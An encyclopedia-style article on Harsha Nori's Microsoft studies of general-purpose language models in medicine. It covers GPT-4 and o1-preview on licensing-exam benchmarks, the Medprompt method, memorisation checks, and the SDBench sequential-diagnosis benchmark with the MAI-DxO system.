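# Harsha Nori on general-purpose AI in medicine, medical benchmarks and safe clinical use

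## Who Harsha Nori is and what the medical studies tested

Harsha Nori is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft and the first-listed author of four studies, which appeared between March 2023 and June 2025, on how well large language models handle medical problems. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Across the four studies, Nori and colleagues argue that general-purpose models, which their makers have not specialised for any single field, can match or beat models built for medicine. They also argue that exam-style tests are a poor guide to whether a model is ready for practice, and that clinical use must wait for evidence from real settings and for oversight. There is some tension between the first two claims, since much of the evidence for the first consists of exam scores.

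### Career

Nori worked on other kinds of machine learning before medical language models. According to Microsoft's biography, Nori graduated from the Georgia Institute of Technology and worked as an applied scientist on malware detection, large-scale experiments and forecasting before joining Aether, the company's internal group on AI, engineering and ethics. As director of research engineering there, Nori led a team that turned research on responsible AI into open-source tools.

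One of those tools is InterpretML, which Nori co-founded. It gives developers models simple enough that a person can see how they reach a prediction, such as linear models and lists of rules, and methods for explaining the predictions of more complex models. Rich Caruana, Nori and three colleagues announced the library in a post listed on Microsoft's *News & features* page. They argued that people need to understand AI systems that affect their lives, partly so that developers can find the faults. Nori later worked on Guidance, a library that helps developers write better prompts (the text they give a language model) and control the model's output. Two of the four medical studies are largely about prompts.

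Nori began working on health full time at Microsoft AI, the division behind the Copilot assistant. The division launched a consumer health effort at the end of 2024, according to King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025). By July 2025 Nori was "head of AI at Microsoft AI Health", according to Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025). In March 2026 Nori and four co-authors wrote the post that launched Copilot Health, a service that combines a user's medical records with data from wearable devices. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) presents the service as a step towards "medical superintelligence".

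### The four studies and their authors

The series began in March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested how well the model would do on medical exam questions with no medical training and the simplest prompts they could write. Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft, and the fifth, Scott Mayer McKinney, worked at OpenAI.

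That left open how much better GPT-4 might do with more careful prompting. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues asked in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* whether prompts alone could make it outperform the best medically trained models. They developed a method called Medprompt. The paper has eighteen authors, and McKinney was again the only one at OpenAI.

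A year later OpenAI had o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) asked whether elaborate prompting still helped such a model. McKinney was one of the seven authors, and the other six were at Microsoft.

In June 2025 the group moved from exam questions to step-by-step diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors and models reached the right diagnosis, and what their tests would cost, when they started from a short summary and had to ask for every further finding and order every test. They built a benchmark, SDBench, and a system, MAI-DxO, that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. All fifteen authors are listed under Microsoft AI. Apart from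 Nori, only Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of all four papers.

These affiliations matter when reading the results. OpenAI made the models at the centre of the first three papers and employed one of the authors. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI before the series began and now has its own health product, Copilot Health. It started out free, but Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026) reports that the company expects it to become a paid service. The launch post by Gross and colleagues cites MAI-DxO as groundwork for Copilot Health.

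None of this makes the numbers wrong. Most of the exam questions in the first three papers are public, so other researchers can run the same tests. SDBench was harder to check, because King and Nori said when they announced it that it was not yet publicly available. The tie to OpenAI also gave Nori and colleagues access to GPT-4 as it was before its safety training, so they could measure how that training affected its exam scores. They had no such access to Google's medical models, which were closed to the public, and had to take those scores from papers by Google, which also had an interest in its own models.

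### General-purpose models, fine-tuning and prompting

General-purpose models are trained on a very large and varied body of text. Google's PaLM, for example, was trained on web documents, books, Wikipedia and computer code. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, thought it likely that this data included a significant amount of medical content. "General-purpose" therefore means only that the model had no extra training aimed at medicine, though its original training data may have included a good deal of medical text.

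Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. PaLM has 540 billion of them. There are two broad ways to adapt a model to a field. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples and makes lasting changes to the parameters. Prompting changes only the input, so its effect lasts only for that exchange.

One question in the GPT-4 study illustrates the difference. It describes a 28-year-old man who has blood in his urine and lived in sub-Saharan Africa until six months ago. It also gives a blood count and a list of possible causes, including a chemical toxin, interstitial cystitis (a chronic bladder condition) and the correct answer, schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection common in that region.

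To fine-tune a model for questions like this, a developer would train it on thousands of solved ones. A developer who relies on prompting has several options:

- **Zero-shot prompting** gives the model the question and the answer choices, with no worked examples.
- **Few-shot prompting** places a few solved questions, often five, before the man's case. They show the model what sort of answer to give.
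- **Chain of thought** has the model write out its reasoning before it answers: the man comes from a region where the parasite is common, blood in the urine is a typical sign, the other causes fit less well. A developer can ask for this directly or supply examples that contain such reasoning. Each written step then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next.
- **Ensembling** runs the model several times on the same question, with some randomness, and combines the answers. If eight runs out of eleven end at schistosomiasis and three at interstitial cystitis, the majority decides. The price is eleven runs in place of one.

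Nori and colleagues call such methods run-time strategies because they improve a model's answers while it is in use, without retraining. A reasoning model such as o1-preview has part of this built in. OpenAI trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to work through a problem before giving its final response. The model produces a chain of thought without being asked, and OpenAI advises users not to ask for one.

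The man's case also shows how the sequential diagnosis study differs from the other three. An exam question would include his years in Africa, but an SDBench case might begin with only a man who has blood in his urine, and the model would learn where he had lived only if it asked.

### The exams and the test sets

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is the series of exams that doctors must pass to practise there without supervision. Medical students typically take Step 1, which covers core subjects such as pathology and physiology, after their preclinical training. They take Step 2, which covers diagnosis and patient management, at the end of their medical degree. Step 3 tests whether residents, who are doctors in postgraduate training, can apply what they know on their own. Candidates need to answer roughly 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the threshold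 varies by year. Step 3 also includes 13 computer-simulated cases, for which the GPT-4 study has no scores.

For that study Nori and colleagues bought two sets of official practice material from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. One had 2,173 questions and the other 376. Much of the other research relies on MedQA, a public collection of USMLE-style questions from unofficial sources. Its US test set has 1,273 questions, usually with four choices each, so guessing would score about 25%. The results these papers report "on the USMLE" come from practice questions or MedQA, not from the live exam, which no model sat.

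MedQA is one part of MultiMedQA, a suite of seven datasets that Google researchers assembled to test language models on medicine. Four of the seven have fixed answer choices, and Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give their sizes:

| Dataset | Content | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | Questions in the style of the USMLE | 1,273 |
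| MedMCQA | Questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about the abstract of a research paper | 500 |
| MMLU, six topics | Anatomy, genetics, clinical knowledge and related subjects | 1,089 |

Nori and colleagues count each MMLU topic separately, which is why the Medprompt paper lists nine benchmark datasets. The other three parts of MultiMedQA are LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA. They consist of health questions from the public that need written answers, which a computer cannot simply mark right or wrong. Nori and colleagues left them out of the GPT-4 study because experts would have had to judge each answer, and the Medprompt benchmarks also omit them. The omission matters because Google's case for a specially trained model rested largely on written answers.

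### Why medicine seemed to need its own models

When Nori and colleagues began the series, most researchers who wanted a language model for medicine gave it medical training. Nori and colleagues describe a "prevalent assumption" that general models could not match specialists without it. The assumption was sound for early models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, which were small and whose developers had limited computing power. A small model can learn only so much, so it made sense to focus on biomedical text, such as the research abstracts in the PubMed database, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Nori and colleagues agree that this gave first-generation models an "unambiguous advantage".

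Google's figures show roughly how large the advantage could be. PubMedGPT, a model of 2.7 billion parameters trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% on MedQA. Singhal and colleagues report that the smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion parameters and general training, did only slightly better than chance. The comparison is loose because the developers prepared and tested the two models in different ways, but the specialized model did better, as researchers expected.

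A much larger general-purpose model scored higher than the small medical ones. Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM that Google had trained to follow general instructions, reached 67.6% on MedQA, about 17 points above PubMedGPT. On PubMedQA it beat BioGPT by only 0.8 points. The small medical models therefore came closest on questions about PubMed abstracts, the kind of text they had trained on, and licensing-exam questions were less like that text. By the end of 2022, Google's results were already weakening the exam-based argument for medical pretraining, though Google still went on to build a medical model.

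Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's written answers to consumer health questions agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. They thought 29.7% of the model's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians' answers. To improve on these results, Google introduced Med-PaLM in December 2022 in a preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* by Singhal, Azizi and Tu (2022). The team used instruction prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a few examples from clinicians to train a small set of extra numbers that act as a fixed opening to every prompt.

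After this tuning, agreement with the consensus rose to 92.6% and potentially harmful replies fell to 5.9%, both close to the clinicians' level. The share of replies with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, perhaps because the replies had become longer. Only one clinician rated each reply, and there were only 140 questions, so small differences mean little. The gains in consensus and safety are too large to dismiss for that reason. They were better evidence for the assumption than exam scores were, since a general model might know the medicine and still need medical training to answer patients well.

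Med-PaLM 2, which followed in May 2023, was more specialised. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a newer general model, on about 193,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and only 64 examples of written answers, weighting the written answers to make up a quarter of the training mixture. They called this a "best of both worlds" approach because it added medical training to a strong general model. Med-PaLM 2 held the best published score on MedQA when Nori and colleagues set out to beat it with prompts alone.

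## Whether general-purpose models can match specialised medical ones

Nori and colleagues argue that a large general-purpose model, guided only by its prompt, can outscore the best medically trained models on multiple-choice medical benchmarks. Their claim covers only exam questions, and they do not argue that medical training is useless.

On MedQA, which all three exam studies used, general-purpose and specialised models have repeatedly overtaken one another:

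| Date | System | Type | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Specialised | 67.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, five-shot | General-purpose | 81.4% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Specialised | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | General-purpose | 90.2% |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Specialised | 91.1% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | General-purpose | 96.0% (94.9% without ensembling) |
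| September 2026 | Darwin | Specialised | 100% (on 660 questions) |

The scores from 2022 to 2024 are out of date, but the older studies are still useful because they show how general-purpose models caught up. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI reference tool for doctors, developed Darwin. In the company's test, the general-purpose models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.7% and 99.1%, or about two and six wrong answers out of 660, according to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. We can learn almost nothing about the value of medical training from gaps that small.

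### GPT-4 with simple prompts

In the March 2023 study, Nori and colleagues used a prompt containing only a one-line introduction, the question and the answer choices. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. For the five-shot version, they picked the examples at random from the same dataset.

With five examples, GPT-4 scored 86.65% on the larger set of official USMLE practice questions, the Self Assessment, and 86.70% on the smaller Sample Exam. With no examples, it scored 83.76% and 84.31%. The paper's introduction mislabels the five-example scores as zero-shot, but its results tables label them correctly. All four scores are more than 20 points above the passing mark of roughly 60%. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 53.61% and 58.78% with five examples. About one in seven Self Assessment questions referred to a picture or graph that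 the text-only version of GPT-4 never received, yet it still answered about 70% of those questions correctly.

On MedQA, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five examples in its prompt. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2%, even with a more elaborate method that used chain-of-thought examples and ensembling. On PubMedQA, however, GPT-4's best score was 75.2%, below the 79.0% of Flan-PaLM, the general model Med-PaLM was built on.

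### How Medprompt works

Nori and colleagues had left better prompting for later work, and Medprompt was the result. A developer first prepares a pool of examples from a benchmark's training questions, which come with correct answers:

1. An embedding model converts each training question into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
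2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each training question and chooses an answer.
3. The program compares this answer with the correct one. If GPT-4 was wrong, the program discards the question, on the assumption that the reasoning is unreliable too.

The program then handles each test question as follows:

4. It converts the test question into a vector and retrieves the five nearest training questions. The distance between vectors *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is zero when they point the same way.
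5. It builds a prompt from those five questions, GPT-4's reasoning and the answers, and adds the test question with its answer choices in random order.
6. GPT-4 reasons and answers. The program does this five times, with a new order of choices each time, and takes the most common answer.

For the man with blood in his urine, the five examples might include other travellers with parasitic infections. The answer options are shuffled because language models tend to pick certain positions in a list more often, whatever the option there. If GPT-4 picks schistosomiasis both when it is option A and when it is option D, position probably did not decide the answer.

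Nori and colleagues added these techniques one at a time to see how much each contributed. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a blog post about the research, gives the MedQA score after each addition:

| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Reasoning added to the examples | 87.3% | 3.4 |
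| Nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Five shuffled runs and a majority vote | 90.2% | 1.8 |

Nori and colleagues report that the last step added 2.2 points, but the gain calculated from the scores is 1.8. They also caution that the gains depend on the order in which they added the steps.

The largest gain came from reasoning, although telling GPT-4 to "think step by step" had not helped in the March study. Medprompt gave the model worked examples of reasoning instead of just an instruction. In a separate test with five fixed examples and no ensembling, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% with reasoning that clinical experts had written for Google. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations, which were longer and more detailed, may have suited the model better.

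Some of the improvement since March may have come from a newer model. Zero-shot GPT-4 scored 78.9% in March and 81.7% in the later tests, and Nori and colleagues have since identified the model behind Medprompt as GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on the 1,273 test questions, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Medprompt therefore gave about 47 fewer wrong answers, or 27% fewer. It also needed only five model calls per question, while Google's most elaborate method for Med-PaLM 2 needed 44.

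Researchers who keep adjusting a prompt using the same questions may end up with one that works only on those questions. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these "eyes-off" questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not fitted the prompt too closely to the benchmark. The check does not rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, which they tested for separately.

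They also tried Medprompt on eight exam sets outside the medical benchmarks. Six covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and two contained questions for nurses. Medprompt beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.3 points, close to its 7.1-point gain on the medical sets. Because all of these subjects except nursing are far from medicine, the result supports the view that Medprompt is a general method despite its name.

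### What o1-preview changed

Medprompt used examples to draw reasoning out of GPT-4. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason without them, which made much of the elaborate prompting unnecessary. Nori and colleagues report a MedQA score of 96.0% for o1-preview and label it zero-shot. In a blog post, however, Microsoft labels such scores "0 shot ensemble" in one chart and gives a zero-shot baseline of 94.9%. According to the post, a majority vote over 15 runs adds 1.1 points, which would bring the baseline to exactly 96.0%, so the higher figure is probably an ensemble score. Even the baseline is well above Medprompt's 90.2% and the 91.1% of Med-Gemini, a Google model with medical fine-tuning and access to web search.

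GPT-4 with Medprompt still outscored o1-preview on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, 95.8% to 93.6%. On the official USMLE practice questions, o1-preview beat the original GPT-4's zero-shot scores by about 7 to 11 points on five of the six parts. On the sixth, Step 3 of the Self Assessment, it scored 80.7%, below GPT-4's 81.3%.

Nori and colleagues then tested which prompting techniques still helped. Microsoft's post gives the results:

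| Prompt for o1-preview | Average over the benchmarks | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Short zero-shot prompt | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Detailed description of the task | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Five nearest examples | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Majority vote over 15 runs | 95.5% | 96.0% |

With o1-preview, retrieved examples, a central part of Medprompt, lowered the MedQA score by 2.2 points, and random examples lowered it by 1.4. Retrieved examples raised the MedMCQA score by 1.2 points, but on average few-shot prompting made the model worse. Ensembling helped on every benchmark. On MedQA, the model scored 95.1% when told to take its time and 94.3% when told to reply quickly.

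At October 2024 prices, each four-point gain in accuracy on the full MedQA test raised the cost about tenfold. GPT-4o, a cheaper general-purpose model, reached 88% for about $5 when given a few examples. With Medprompt, it reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview reached about 96% for $500 with five runs per question. Even that last option cost only about 40 cents a question. Medprompt was still useful for anyone who wanted good accuracy from a cheaper model.

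The larger change was that much of the work moved from developers to OpenAI. In 2023, developers had to build the examples and the voting system around GPT-4. OpenAI did much of that work when it trained o1-preview, so developers could write simpler prompts, but their results depended more on OpenAI.

### Whether medical training itself helps

All three studies compare finished systems. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies and had different base models, the general models from which developers start. GPT-4's lead could mean that medical training adds little, or that GPT-4 was the stronger model to begin with. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between the two, but to find out what medical training does, researchers need to test the same model with and without it. Google's early results allow a rough version of that test, because Med-PaLM was Flan-PaLM with medical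 tuning. The tuning improved the model's written answers but left its MedQA score almost unchanged, at 67.2% compared with 67.6% before.

Medprompt also relied on medical data. Its examples came from medical questions with correct answers, the same kind of material Google had used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2, although Nori and colleagues write that their methods make no specific use of domain expertise. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 81.7%, below Med-PaLM 2. This objection is weaker for o1-preview, which scored 94.9% with no examples in the prompt.

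Some of Medprompt's leads were also very small. On PubMedQA it beat Med-PaLM 2 by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question out of 500. Nori and colleagues write that it outperformed all other models on every benchmark, but their table shows a tie with Med-PaLM 2 at 95.2% on MMLU's professional medicine questions. The lead on MedMCQA is much firmer, at 79.1% to 72.3% on more than 4,000 questions.

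The Medprompt paper ends by calling fine-tuning an important avenue for research and suggesting that it might work well in combination with prompting.

Later researchers made the missing comparison between medical models and the general models they were built from, with mixed results. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares ten medical language models with their base models, using the best prompt for each. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical version did better in 26.7% of cases, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

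Other medical models have improved on their base models. Google built MedGemma from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports a 10.8% improvement over the base models on tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as simulated consultations. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 benchmarks, and the six medical models almost always did better than their base models. They left out older medical models with outdated bases, which may explain part of the disagreement. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, also attributes the weakness of many medical models partly to old base models, and partly to training on research literature instead of patient records.

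Even successful medical training has not closed the gap with the strongest general-purpose models. In Warner and colleagues' ranking on questions with checkable answers, general-purpose models took the first seven places, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. On open-ended tasks it came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar gap between the company's own models. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 85.3% on MedQA, while the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.3% and 95.1%. On MedXpertQA, a harder exam set, MedGemma scored 21.8%, and the two Gemini models scored 67.7% and 78.2%. Medical training can improve a model of a given size, but so far a much stronger base model has helped more on these tests.

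### Clinical products against general-purpose models

Doctors usually choose between finished products, and many of the specialised ones search the medical literature before answering. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two such products with three general-purpose models. They used 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores written health answers against criteria from physicians.

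| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The general-purpose models averaged 94.1% on MedQA and the clinical products 89.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.056). The gap on HealthBench was larger and significant. HealthBench also tests written answers, which Nori and colleagues had left out. However, OpenAI created HealthBench, one of its models graded the answers, and another of its models came first.

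Vishwanath and colleagues could not say why the clinical products did worse, because the companies do not disclose how they built them. The search step may retrieve the wrong material, the underlying model may use that material badly, or the general-purpose models may simply be stronger.

*Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026, with newer general-purpose models and the same overall result. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that reviewers had worried that the general-purpose models had already trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the general-purpose models again did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, found this part among the most compelling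 but noted that such ratings favour fluent, conversational models.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, objecting to the benchmarks and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest because the researchers had asked for access to its system for their own medical AI. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stood by the results and the disclosures. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models, but the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The two studies have conflicting results on doctors' ratings of answers to real questions, which are better evidence than exam scores.

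Some doctors use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general-purpose model for a second opinion.

### Predictions from hospital records

The strongest evidence for specialised training comes from tasks very different from exams, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, how long they will stay and whether an insurer will refuse a claim. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, built a benchmark of five such tasks from 668,331 notes in health records. Oermann is also an author of this paper, so the evidence for each side comes partly from the same group at New York University.

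The team trained a family of small models, Lang1, on a mixture of internet text and hospital records. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the predicted outcome, such as a return to hospital, than to one who did not. Guessing gives 50%. Without fine-tuning, both general-purpose and specialised models did poorly on four of the five tasks, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Lang1 beat fine-tuned general-purpose models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such predictions require fine-tuning on the task, and that earlier training on hospital records makes the fine-tuning more efficient.

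*ReMedi* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict which patients would die, it gave nearly all of them the same prediction and was right 49.3% of the time. A prompted medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, reached only 61.5%, while a model fine-tuned on real outcomes reached 88.9%. This is probably because prompting can draw out only what a model has already learned, and published text contains much medical knowledge but little about what happened to a particular hospital's patients.

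Signs of this limit appeared before GPT-4 came out. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that PubMedGPT, which was trained on medical research, did no better at interpreting clinical notes than much smaller models trained on such notes. This suggested that exam knowledge and the ability to read a patient's record are partly separate skills.

Specialised models do not always do better on hospital records, however. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests whether a model can answer questions about a patient's history over several hospital admissions, and its medical models did not consistently beat the best general-purpose ones. MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version did best among the medical models, mainly because it was good at declining questions that could not be answered from the record, but it was weak at combining evidence from different admissions. Combining evidence depends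 on careful reading of a long text, which general-purpose models also learn, whereas forecasting who will return to hospital depends on patterns in past outcomes.

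## What medical benchmarks show and what they miss

A medical benchmark can understate a model's ability and still overstate its readiness for practice. Better prompts raised GPT-4's MedQA score by more than eight points. But even the higher score came from questions that supplied the relevant findings and listed the possible answers, while clinicians usually have to identify both themselves.

King and Nori wrote in 2025 that multiple-choice tests "favor memorization over deep understanding" and make AI systems look more competent than they are. Nori and colleagues had already warned in the GPT-4 study of a "large gap" between passing exams and working well in a clinic.

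### Memorisation

If a model saw the exam questions during training, its score may partly reflect recall. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so Nori and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's output. They called it the memorization effects Levenshtein detector, or MELD:

1. A program cuts a question in half and gives the model the first half.
2. The model continues the text, with randomness switched off, until it has written as much as the missing half.
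3. The program compares this continuation with the real second half. Their similarity is 2*M* / *T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1.
4. A score of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match.

GPT-4 reproduced text from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On the two official USMLE sets, it never reached 50% overlap. Nori and colleagues say the official questions are behind a paywall, but their appendix gives public web links for the smaller set.

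The USMLE result is weak evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the questions, because MELD detects only near-verbatim recitation. A model might have learned from a question that certain symptoms go with a certain answer and still be unable to repeat the wording. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a match is strong evidence of memorisation but that the lack of one does not rule it out.

A new exam is a better check for whether a model has memorised the answers. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. They used 275 questions in Japanese, leaving out those with images or more than one correct answer. o1-preview answered 270 correctly, or 98.2%, against a pass mark of about 80%. Since it could not have memorised these questions, its high scores on other exams are probably not just recall.

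Candidates also fail the Japanese exam if they choose four or more "forbidden options", however well they do otherwise. Nori and colleagues did not apply this rule, but o1-preview gave only five wrong answers, so it would have failed only if at least four of them were forbidden. Still, the rule accounts for some mistakes being much worse than others, whereas an accuracy score counts them all equally.

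### Clues in the questions

A model can also do well by exploiting how exam questions are written. With five examples in its prompt, the text-only GPT-4 correctly answered 70% of the Self Assessment questions with missing images and 80% of those in the Sample Exam. One question describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause and explained that the history alone pointed to acid reflux. That is a reasonable inference, but a correct answer reached this way is not evidence that a model can read such a photograph.

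Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, examined this problem in newer models that can process images. The work comes from Microsoft Research. Nori is not an author, but Eric Horvitz and Matthew Lungren, who both co-wrote the SDBench paper, are. The team took 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored as follows:

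| Version of the questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did almost twice as well as chance. It fell to chance when the researchers replaced the wrong options, which suggests that the original options had helped it guess or recall the answer. The effect of reordering is less certain, since a difference of 5.7 points amounts to only ten questions.

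GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer. But a doctor would probably prefer that to a confident guess.

For another 40 questions, the team replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although Gu and colleagues note that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Newer models still did better than older ones under these stricter conditions, so part of the progress on benchmarks is real.

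### Saturation and faulty answer keys

By late 2024 the exams were also becoming too easy to separate the best models. o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, missing only about 51 questions. Google researchers had found that a small but notable share of MedQA questions had wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording. Nori and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached the highest score the data allows. A model loses a mark when it gives the medically correct answer to a question with a wrong key, so its score can understate its ability.

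Nori and colleagues called for harder benchmarks that are closer to real medical problems. Seven months later they released their results on one.

### How SDBench works

SDBench, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, consists of 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025, each a detailed account of a real patient who was hard to diagnose. Nori and colleagues reduced each case to an opening summary of two or three sentences. After reading it, a doctor or model can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

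A language model called the Gatekeeper, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full case file. It reveals a finding only in response to a specific request, and it does not interpret results. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, but this implied that the request was off track and discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry.

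A second model, the Judge, runs on o3 and scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the core disease is right and the patient's care would be largely the same.

Another program adds up the cost. It matches each test to US billing codes and takes prices from a large American health system's 2023 list. An unbroken series of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300. Tracking the total cost discourages a model from ordering every possible scan, and the total is also a rough measure of the burden of tests on patients.

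### The five roles of MAI-DxO

Each of the five doctors in MAI-DxO's simulated panel has a different job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would reveal little.
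- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. In one version, a separate model call tracks spending, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its price.

Nori and colleagues print the full record of one case, which they ran on the day the NEJM published it. It began with a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel first asked questions and learned that she was very thirsty, passed a lot of urine and had recently begun taking desmopressin. When it asked why, the Gatekeeper replied that she had central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes the body lose water. The panel also asked about earlier scans, which had shown thickened tissue around both kidneys.

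It then listed three possibilities: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare illness in which immune cells build up in the organs) and lymphoma. A cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4 came back normal, so IgG4-related disease dropped to third place. Dr. Challenger had pointed out that bone changes would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, and the panel ordered leg X-rays, a biopsy and a genetic test. All three supported Erdheim-Chester disease, which was the correct diagnosis.

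The Gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it invented the IgG4 result, the X-ray findings and the description of the biopsy. This is a weakness of the method because invented results may fit the disease more neatly than real ones, which can be borderline or misleading. That could make the cases easier for both doctors and models, so it is a bigger problem for their absolute scores than for the comparison between them.

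### Accuracy and cost

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
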